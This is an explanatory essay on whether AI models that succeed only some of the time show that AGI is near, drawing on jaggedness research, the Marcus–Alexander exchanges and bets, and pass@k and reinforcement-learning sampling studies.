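# Whether AI systems that behave like general intelligence only some of the time show how close AGI is

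## The two arguments, and what "close" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Current AI models often do things that seem to need such an intelligence and then fail at something similar or easier, and people disagree about whether this pattern shows that AGI is close. A recent example is GPT-6.2 Astra, a language model (a program that learns mainly from very large amounts of text) that OpenAI released in November 2026. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra control of a simulated humanoid robot, let it practise each of ten tasks five times, and then scored it in ten new scenes per task. Astra succeeded in all ten scenes of a task that involved working out a sum and setting it on an abacus with the robot's hands, and in all ten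 of another that involved fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. But when it had to move laundry from a chair into a washing machine, no scene ended with any laundry in the drum.

According to the proximity argument, such a record shows that the ability already exists and only has to become dependable, so AGI is near. According to the different-kind argument, uneven performance indicates that the system works by means other than general intelligence, and its successes do not measure how near AGI is.

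How much the laundry matters depends on what AGI means, and definitions differ. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, traces the term's popularity to researchers around 2000 who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Early tests of a general machine were physical as well as mental. In one, which people often credit to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home. Robots kept struggling with objects, and common definitions dropped physical tasks. Astra's trouble with the laundry is serious by the coffee test but hardly counts under a definition that covers only what a person can do at a computer. Astra also has failures that count under both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found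 that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

Under OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most work of economic value. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of levels and put ChatGPT at the lowest AGI level, "emerging". The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that general intelligence doesn't exist in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities and some of these work against each other. Other researchers have since tried to score AGI. In September 2026, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that the company's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Marcus (2026) disputed this claim in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*.

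The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, September 2023), a working paper about office professionals using AI, describes a frontier with some tasks within AI's reach and others, seemingly about as hard, beyond it. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the term "jagged intelligence" on 25 July 2024 to describe models that solve complex mathematics problems but cannot tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied within minutes with a link to it, and Karpathy acknowledged that he might have come across the phrase there.

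The change of noun from "frontier" to "intelligence" matters a little, because it makes jaggedness sound like a fact about what sort of mind a tool has rather than which tasks it is good for. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) use something closer to the older sense in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They point out that people are uneven too, so they measure a model against a human population and call it jagged only where its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human one. A model that was much worse than people at everything, by the same margin, would not be jagged at all. Jaggedness in this sense is a difference from people and doesn't show how the model works.

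### Four kinds of inconsistency

People use "inconsistent" for several different findings, and these do not carry the same weight.

The abacus and the laundry are an example of inconsistency between tasks, which also occurs in office work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which are models that carry out jobs on a computer by themselves. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex jobs writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model. These figures are weak evidence about why the agents failed. They may have the ability to write such code but use that ability badly, or they may lack it.

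Inconsistency between repeated attempts is more informative, because a model that gets the same problem right on one try and wrong on the next can solve it, barring lucky guesses. Inconsistency between wordings seems at first to suggest the opposite. If a model solves a problem but fails when someone rephrases it without changing its meaning, the success may have depended on the phrasing.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google, measured these two together, using 544 easy prompts in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them; another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try and got at least one answer right in every family. On average, they got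 all four right in only 85.8% of families. Much of that drop would occur even if the errors were independent, since four independent answers, each with a 96% to 98% chance of being right, will all be right 85% to 92% of the time. So the best models' errors look more like scattered slips than an inability to answer whole families of questions.

AI systems can also be inconsistent between short and long tasks. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research jobs that would take a person two to four hours. An agent may be able to do each part of such a job separately but still fail at the whole. Small errors might accumulate, or the long job might require something that short ones never do, such as noticing in the third hour that the plan from the first was wrong. Either explanation could produce the same success rate.

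### The proximity argument

Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Success on an unfamiliar task, one that training did not cover, needs a general ability, and current models sometimes succeed on such tasks.
2. Their failures on similar or easier tasks are lapses in performance. The competence is there, and something on the occasion got in its way.
3. Making an ability dependable is easier than creating it.

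It follows that the hard part is over and AGI is close.

We ordinarily distinguish competence from performance. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly can still add. The results on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions fit this distinction fairly well, because the best models succeeded at least once in every family. The history of the last two years fits it too. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) reports that many of the flaws critics such as Karpathy listed a year or two earlier have since gone, and quotes the economist Alex Imas as saying that "the valleys in the technology are closing."

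A valley can close in two ways, though. A general ability may have become steadier, in which case gaps that nobody has looked at should be closing too. Or a company may have found a particular weakness and trained it away, leaving undiscovered ones unchanged. Metz describes companies finding shortcomings and fixing them, which could fit either explanation. To tell which is right, one would have to test the models on weaknesses that nobody had published.

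The claim about unfamiliar tasks is hard to test because outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on. Mitchell's Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* recounts that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Most likely, its training data included the earlier problems or very similar ones. This is much less of a concern for problems that nobody had solved before, since their solutions were not on the internet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. It is unclear whether such a success requires general ability or only very strong mathematical ability.

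The last of the three premises is probably the weakest. In Artificial Analysis' robot test, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes across all the models. It would be odd to conclude that most of the work of getting a robot to load a dishwasher is done, yet the proximity argument implies this, because the ability has appeared five times. When success is this rare, "making it dependable" may be the same task as creating the ability. The premise is much more plausible for a model that is right 97% of the time, and the argument gives no rule for the cases in between.

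### The different-kind argument

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Mechanisms other than general intelligence can produce the same successes.
2. Errors reveal which mechanism is at work, and the models' errors are unlike a person's.
3. More successes of the same sort need not turn one kind of system into the other.

It follows that the successes do not measure nearness to AGI.

Mitchell's essay states this view in full. Her example of the first premise is a neural network from 2018 that sorted pictures of skin lesions into benign and malignant with high accuracy. The network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. Someone who saw only its score would have thought it knew something about skin. François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, holds a broader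 version of this view. "AI does not have general intelligence," he told Metz. "What it has is a lot of different skills." He said this in the spring of 2026, when the leading models could not master his newest puzzles. OpenAI has since reported a score of 99.9% on them, so anyone who holds the view today can no longer base it on those failures.

The usual evidence for the claim that errors reveal the mechanism is that human abilities go together. Karpathy wrote that in people a lot of knowledge and problem-solving ability is highly correlated and improves together from birth to adulthood. Mitchell adds that one human skill can often predict similar skills, and that this fails for AI. Willison (2024) quoted a comment that OpenAI's o3 model's failures on very easy tasks were a sign of "fundamental differences with human intelligence".

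That step is too quick. Abilities do go together across models, to some degree. Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, asked models for as many distinct ideas as they could produce, on general questions and on scientific ones, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.76. This is the same sort of evidence that psychologists cite for general intelligence in people, though the two tests had nearly the same format, which makes a high correlation less surprising. The same study also has something for the other side. The stronger models varied more from question to question, with a flood of ideas on some and very few on others. (Part of that is to be expected of any count with no upper limit, since a higher average leaves more room for spread.)

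Strange errors could also come from strange training rather than from a different mechanism. Mitchell has another reason to think the mechanism is different, which doesn't depend on the errors. People explore the world, have bodies and care about the consequences of their actions, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next word. Next-word prediction describes the first stage of training better than the later ones. Metz explains that companies now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model works through thousands of problems and learns which methods lead to right answers. This is still very different from how children learn, but it involves more than predicting text.

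The third premise is easy to accept because it is only that more successes *need not* change the kind of system, which leaves open that they might. The conclusion is also modest. It removes one way of measuring the distance to AGI without providing another estimate, so accepting the whole argument is not by itself a reason to think that AGI is far off.

### Three senses of "close"

Part of the trouble is that "close" can mean three things. A system can be close to general intelligence in mechanism, if it works in much the same way. It can be close in coverage, if it can do all but a few of the tasks that people can. Or AGI can be close in time, if someone will build it soon.

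Something can be close to AGI in one of these senses but not the other. A young child has whatever general intelligence people have, and so is as close in mechanism as anything could be, yet can do few adult tasks and will need many years to learn the rest. Conversely, a system with enough separate skills could do nearly everything without resembling a human mind. Such a system might even count as AGI, because the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed the ladder of grades chose to judge what a system does, not how it does it.

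Even if AI systems can already do most of the tasks on a list, AGI may be a long way off, because the remaining tasks may be the hardest. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and in 2026 every language model that Artificial Analysis tested still failed a task involving a chair with some laundry on it. Conversely, AGI could arrive soon even if today's models are the wrong kind of system and have a great deal left to learn, because they might speed up the research that produces the right kind. OpenAI's agents, which completed 46% of multi-hour research jobs, are a step in that direction.

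The proximity argument starts with a claim about mechanism (a general ability exists) and ends with a claim about time (AGI will be here soon). Connecting the two requires estimates of how many tasks remain and how fast reliability improves on them, and a model's occasional successes provide neither. The different-kind argument, if it is sound, shows that current models are far from AGI in mechanism, but shows nothing about the other two senses of "close". A person could consistently believe that current models are nothing like a mind, that they will do nearly all office work within a few years, and that automating shirt folding will take another twenty.

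### How much mixed results can show

Suppose someone gives a probability of 30% to the view that a certain model lacks only reliability, and 70% to the view that it lacks something more. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Mixed results, brilliant in one place and poor in another, are unsurprising on either view. Say that their probability is 0.6 if the model lacks only reliability and 0.4 if it lacks more. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

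0.30 × 0.6 / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39

The probability has gone from 30% to about 39%, so someone who doubted the reliability view before still doubts it. Reaching 90% would take evidence 21 times as likely on the reliability view as on the other, and this evidence is one and a half times as likely. More anecdotes about the same model would not close the gap, because they are not independent. A defender of the different-kind argument would dispute even the direction of the change and say that mixed results are more likely from a different kind of system. Swapping the 0.6 and the 0.4 lowers the probability from 30% to 22%.

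Mixed results discriminate weakly because the phrase lumps together things that point in opposite directions. Suppose the mixed results come in two sorts: failures that go away on a second try or with more time to reason, and failures that stay. The invented probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 might then divide like this:

| What the tester finds | Probability if only reliability is lacking | Probability if more is lacking | Revised probability of the reliability view |
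|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed results, failures go away | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% |
| Mixed results, failures stay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 12.5% |
| Mixed results, no further detail | 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% |

The headline "it solves hard problems and fails at easy ones" fits all three rows. A tester who only counts the failures stays at 39%, while one who investigates them moves to either 68% or 12.5%. This is roughly what Marcus meant when he called the robustness of GPT-6 Astra's new abilities the key question about them.

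A real model can fit different rows on different tasks. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, extra reasoning time brought much larger gains on text and symbols than on visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A model with that profile may lack only reliability with text but something more than reliability with images.

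## GPT-2 and GPT-3: text that made sense for a few sentences at a time

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening, such a model can continue it by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it to the text. GPT-2 could keep to a subject and a style for several paragraphs, which earlier models of this kind could not.

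OpenAI's best-known GPT-2 sample begins with two sentences written by a person, about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the style of a science press release, with quotes from a researcher called Pérez. The scientist names the animals "after their distinctive horn, Ovid's Unicorn", although the name Ovid has nothing to do with horns, and GPT-2 describes them as "four-horned" in the next sentence. It later writes that they may have arisen when a human met a unicorn "in a time before human civilization", which assumes that unicorns already existed.

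Sarah Constantin's *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) lists these slips and several from other samples. In a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. In a speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy, scientists rebuild his brain with tissue from his chest. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander observed that the battle scene gets the setting, cast and genre conventions right, but that characters appear and vanish for no reason and the text switches between one Ring and two. He thought it read like a dream. OpenAI had picked out these samples, so they were some of GPT-2's better efforts.

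### Readers and writers on autopilot

Constantin saw the contradictions only when she read carefully. When she skimmed, all the samples looked normal, and a few of her acquaintances found nothing odd even when looking for flaws. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people that it is human, "against humans on autopilot".

Constantin thought that people often talk and write on autopilot too. She quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who had marked student essays for eighteen years. He believed that the median student mostly learns which words go together, and usually gets a question wrong when the answer depends on how the ideas relate. Constantin had seen something similar in job interviews. All the applicants seemed bright to her, but the vast majority could not solve a simple mathematics problem. Those who could had not seemed any brighter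 in conversation, so fluency is poor evidence of reasoning in people as well as in language models.

She concluded that machine learning could do effortless pattern recognition but generally not effortful attention or explicit reasoning. This is close to the different-kind argument, but her title suggests another conclusion. Inferring from four-horned unicorns that GPT-2 has no general intelligence requires a premise such as "a general intelligence does not contradict itself from one sentence to the next". If people are general intelligences only while they concentrate, that premise is false, and inconsistency alone cannot rule out general intelligence.

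I think the logic holds, but Constantin's examples support it less well than they seem to.

Most of them are about reading, and overlooking three extra horns is a different mistake from writing them. A skimming reader may correct an error without noticing it, as people do with a doubled "the". One commenter on Constantin's essay found GPT-2 incoherent in a way they rarely saw in human writing, even online.

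In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, Alexander reported asking a five-year-old and GPT-3, the much larger 2020 successor to GPT-2, the same common-sense questions. The child scored 73% and GPT-3 scored 63%. He also cited the Soviet psychologist A. R. Luria, who told an Uzbek peasant that there were no camels in Germany and asked whether a certain German city had any. The man answered that he had never seen German villages, and that a large city should have camels. Alexander inferred that people build logical reasoning out of pattern-matching, with age, schooling and effort, and that GPT-3 might be at an early stage of the same process. One child and some old interviews are weak evidence for this, but they show that people with normal brains can fail questions that look trivial.

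But people can concentrate when it matters. When one Astral Codex Ten reader compared GPT-3's writing to that of weak college students, another replied that the students were probably up all night and not trying very hard. Such students are able to write better, and a warning or higher stakes can get them to do it. GPT-2's samples cannot show whether the model was also able to write better, because nobody had found a way to elicit the equivalent of more effort from it.

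Changing the prompt sometimes got better answers from GPT-3. Alexander gave a newer version of the model a story in which someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home, and it continued that the keys were now "in my purse". When he recast a similar story as a question and answer, it correctly put the keys on the table in the bar. The model seems to have had an ability that the first wording failed to bring out. In the spring of 2022, researchers also found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some problem sets. The computer scientist Ernest Davis then asked it to think step by step about when Sally's cow, which had died yesterday, would be alive again. Its answer allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow.

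Correction is another way to draw out ability that a system has but hasn't shown. A reader on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a five-year-old who is told what was wrong gets the question right next time, whereas GPT-3 repeats the mistake. Someone else tested this with a story about buying Jack a top. GPT-3 took the top for clothing and wrote that Jack would "like a bottom". When told that the top was a toy, it gave the same answer and explained that a bottom meant trousers or a skirt.

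Marcus objected to the comparison with people for a different reason. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), he wrote that people are lousy at arithmetic, but that nobody could declare a machine an AGI just because it made arithmetic errors. This seems right. Human errors show that a general intelligence can make mistakes, but they give no reason to think that a system that makes mistakes is generally intelligent.

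### Skills that nobody had trained

Alexander made a more direct argument for taking GPT-2 seriously in his essay *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence* (audio version, SSC Podcast, 2019). A machine learning researcher had written to him that GPT-2 was a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet. Alexander replied by comparing plagiarists of increasing skill. The first copies a sentence, the next swaps some words, and a third changes the structure. The best keeps only the concept and puts it in new words, which nobody calls plagiarism. He thought GPT-2 and people were both on this scale, with people much further along.

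The essay also stressed that GPT-2 had picked up skills beyond predicting text, the only task OpenAI had trained it to do. An archived encyclopedia entry, *GPT-2*, lists translating, answering questions and summarising passages. The model did these far less well than the best specialised programs.

This is better evidence than the unicorn story because it concerns breadth, which separates a general system from a chess program. GPT-2 was not trained specifically to summarise, but the web is full of articles with summaries attached, and a model that predicts web pages well has to learn something about how the two relate. So the skills don't show that GPT-2 could handle tasks its training data did not cover, which the proximity argument requires. They do show that one simple training goal can produce many abilities at once, which was a reason to expect more from the method even if GPT-2 itself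 understood nothing.

### Marcus's lists of failures

Marcus expected less from GPT-2. His January 2020 article in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, presented easy prompts that the model had completed badly. He concluded that its knowledge was superficial and unreliable, and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. GPT-3 came out a few months later with roughly a hundred times as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) doubted that GPT-3 was an important step toward AGI and published a new list of failures.

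Alexander went back to both lists in June 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. He had access to a newer version of GPT-3 and gave it the same prompts, word for word. These are some of the results:

| Prompt, shortened | Older model | Newer GPT-3, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five trophies (GPT-2) | Three |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 cookies (GPT-2) | Four |
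| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent ... | English (GPT-2) | German |
| A water bottle breaks and all the water comes out | Some drops of beer remain (GPT-2) | A third of a litre remains |
| Cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it | The drinker dies (GPT-3) | The drinker takes a sip to check the taste |
| A lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court (GPT-3) | Wears it, and prepares an excuse |

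The newer model got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. Alexander gave it four and a half out of six on the prompts that the first GPT-3 had failed, which brings the total to between 9.5 and 11.5 out of 15. He saw a cycle in which critics name a task that they say needs true intelligence, a bigger pattern-matcher does it a year or two later, and the critics name another.

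The second score is weaker evidence than it looks. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that had become worse. Chance could also have raised the score, because these models choose words partly at random. If a model that answers each prompt correctly half the time is retested on six prompts it failed, it will pass four or more about a third of the time without having improved. When Davis reran the full set of questions from the 2020 article, he found fewer absurd answers and some corrected ones, but also some that had become worse, and a much smaller improvement overall.

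The original lists are also biased. Marcus and Davis said they had designed their GPT-3 prompts to be difficult and had left out those that a game running on GPT-3 handled reasonably. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out at the time that one bad answer does not show that a model lacks an ability. None of this casts much doubt on the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which Marcus himself accepted.

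In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus denied that this settled anything. He argued that the examples had only ever illustrated general problems, such as poor physical and social reasoning or losing track of objects. A model could get a given example right because it had seen more text like it, or because someone had added the example itself to its training data. Alexander had partly guarded against this by trying a similar example alongside each of Marcus's. But Marcus's main point was that he and Davis could still break the models easily with new examples. He offered to bet that they would find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access.

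Alexander declined, because he expected them to succeed. He had never claimed that the next model would be free of errors, and he had said himself that fixing a chatbot's listed flaws need not bring it any closer to real intelligence. His disagreement was about the trend. If GPT-2 could solve 20% of all the reasoning problems one might put to a person, and GPT-3 40%, he saw no reason why some later model should not reach 100%. (The percentages were hypothetical.)

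Alexander's and Marcus's estimates were closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Alexander gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift, meaning a basic change in how researchers build AI, so he thought a shift more likely than not. Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI needed one. They differed more over whether the shift would involve symbol manipulation, the explicit handling of rules and propositions that Marcus favours. Marcus put the chance at 80% and Alexander at 34%. Marcus accepted both as bets, but neither can be settled until most people agree that something is AGI.

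Even then, it will be hard to say who was right. In a 2025 discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus wrote that he had mainly claimed in 2022 that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve reasoning or stop models from making things up, and that this still seemed to be true. A reader answered that current models handled his old GPT-2 examples perfectly well. Marcus replied that publicly known examples are not a great test of broad abilities, because companies can train on them. By 2025, companies had also added new kinds of training as well as making models bigger, and one can count those additions as a paradigm shift or as ordinary improvements.

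### The bet on pictures

A narrower bet was settled. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had trouble with compositionality, or combining the parts of a description correctly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected slightly better models to fix this soon. A commenter called Vitor thought the model failed because it lacked "an actual internal world model", and that solving the problem would be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

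They bet $100 on five prompts, to be judged on 1 June 2025. One was the fox, and the others described a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Each prompt named a style, such as stained glass or pixel art. The best model available would make ten pictures per prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

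Three months later he announced, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, that Google's Imagen had already done it. Readers objected, raters at the data-labelling company Surge sided with them, and Alexander withdrew the claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) gives the whole history:

| Date | Model | Prompts right, of five | Scored by |
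|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander |

Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Vitor also conceded, but complained that Alexander had made and withdrawn his claims without consulting him. Alexander apologised in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*.

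Under the best-of-ten rule, a model that failed nine times in ten could have won, so this tested whether the ability would appear at all. GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. Alexander wrote that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which were getting some pictures right "by coincidence". That admission is a problem for the proximity argument, because if the early successes were coincidences, they were not signs of an ability that only had to become reliable, even though a reliable ability did follow within three years.

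Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), accepted the result but denied that it showed mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. In less than an hour he had half a dozen such failures. Alexander answered that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts about as difficult as the old ones, which counts against the idea that it had merely memorised the old ones. Alexander had already reported that it failed a harder prompt combining a fox, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key. He attributed this to something like limited working memory, since people also lose track when a request has too many parts.

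So GPT-4o could reliably combine a few elements but broke down with more of them or with stranger ones. That is real progress on the general problem, but well short of a solution. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and he says much the same about the reasoning of 2026 models. But an expert who looks long enough will find failures in any imperfect system, including people. A better measure would be how long the search takes. Marcus himself expected failures to become much harder to find as AGI came near, but neither he nor Alexander recorded how long each failure took to find from one model to the next.

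Vitor was wrong that the failures would last, and also wrong that drawing these scenes correctly would take something like full human-level AI. GPT-4o drew them without being human-level AI. Alexander recalls a similar case from 1979, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat grandmasters at chess would also be able to find chess boring and prefer poetry. The program that eventually beat them could not play checkers. Each time a system without general intelligence succeeds at a task thought to require it, the next success on such a task becomes weaker evidence that AGI is close.

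The proximity argument also depends on the ability already being present in a system that shows it only now and then. The record from 2019 to 2025 doesn't support that for GPT-2. OpenAI trained new models that could count the cookies, using far more parameters and data and later different methods. Nobody made GPT-2 itself dependable. Someone who read the unicorn text would have been right to say that this way of building AI could improve much further, but would have had no good evidence that GPT-2 could already reason and only needed to do so more often.

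## Problems that a model solves once in many attempts

Gwern Branwen writes of testing language models that "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling a model means having it write an answer, and its answers to the same question can differ. A wrong answer may only mean that the prompt was poor or that the tester made too few attempts. In 2022, for example, Google's PaLM models solved about half of a set of yes-or-no puzzles about who is lying, which is no better than chance, and the bigger versions did as poorly as the smaller ones. When the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning, the biggest version solved nearly all of them.

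The proximity argument relies on the other half of the maxim, that a success shows the ability is there. A success is weaker evidence of the ability if it took many attempts, or if a system without the ability could easily have produced the right answer.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

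pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. A much stricter measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, but only about a 1 in 10^17 chance of solving it ten times in a row.

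| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 1 in 10^17 |
| 25% (guessing among four options) | 94% | nearly 100% | 1 in a million |
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 35% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 90% |

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. The obvious way is to make n attempts, count the c correct ones and put c/n into the formula in place of p. On average this gives too low a figure, because underestimating p lowers the result by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The usual estimator avoids the problem by asking what share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from the n, contains at least one success:

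pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With two successes in 100 attempts, the estimate of pass@10 is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies this estimator to 256 attempts per problem and recommends reporting the whole curve, from k = 1 upwards, because pass@k can rise at one end and fall at the other.

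The second row of the table shows why we should be careful with rare successes. Someone guessing on a four-option question will be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. Guessing can also work on open questions. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Given 8,192 tries, a model with no special training on such problems got every one right at least once. Guessing evenly among the 30 values would have given a 97% chance of solving each problem within 100 tries.

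They also compare two imaginary models. The erratic one solves every problem half the time, and the steady one always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on single attempts. In ten attempts, the erratic model solves 99.9% of the problems at least once, and the steady one solves 50%. If all ten attempts have to succeed, the erratic model falls to 0.1% and the steady one stays at 50%. People who make the proximity argument in effect favor the erratic model, because they assume that reliability is easier to add than new abilities.

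### Ten thousand tries

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how many more problems models could solve when given repeated attempts. They ran up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics, formal proof and programming, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On a set of real issues from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

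Their most extreme result came from Pythia-160M, a model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3. On MATH, a set of fairly hard mathematics problems, it gave the right answer in only 0.27% of single attempts, but it reached the right answer at least once for 57% of the problems when given 10,000 attempts at each.

A tiny model that solves a mathematics problem once in many attempts may have guessed the answer. A person who sets a four-digit padlock to a random number 10,000 times has a 63% chance of opening it, and the answer to a MATH problem is often a small whole number. All eight Pythia models scored zero in 10,000 attempts on programming problems, where a guess will hardly ever pass the tests. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code, but lucky guessing on the mathematics would explain the difference between the mathematics and programming results equally well.

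The researchers read 105 solutions in which a more capable model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had reached the official answer to grade-school problems, and found sound reasoning in over 90%. Of the 15 solutions to problems that the model rarely solved, 11 were sound. Three of the other four were for a problem whose official answer was wrong, so the model had matched it by making a mistake. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, and it solved each of the other 127 problems at least once. For these models and problems, then, the rare successes were mostly not luck.

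A right answer among thousands of wrong ones is useful only if someone can identify it. Unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should) can do this imperfectly for software, and a proof checker can do it for formal proofs. For ordinary mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer and having another model score the answers. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at each MATH problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which the most improved selection method chose a right answer rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

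### What reinforcement learning adds

The third premise of the proximity argument is that making an ability reliable is easier than creating it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers tests this premise directly, because it makes a model more likely to succeed in ways that it already does occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes its existing successes more frequent. Results from single attempts cannot distinguish these possibilities, so they compared models before and after training as the number of attempts per problem, k, grew into the hundreds. If training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts both models get.

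The trained models did better on single attempts, but their base models (the same models before the training) usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. This happened in mathematics, in programming and on problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, success on single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell.

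Lucky guesses probably didn't inflate the base models' scores by much. The programming problems, which are hard to pass by luck, showed the same pattern. Yue and colleagues also read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of them. On AIME, a much harder competition, they found one for five out of six problems, a small sample. They concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". The work was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

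This result partly supports the proximity argument, because training made rare successes more common without anyone having to create the ability first. It also weakens the argument, because the successes did not become dependable. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and with each one the trained model's success rate on single attempts stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. And if training only makes existing successes more common, it does not help with the problems that the base model never solves, which may be the ones that matter for AGI.

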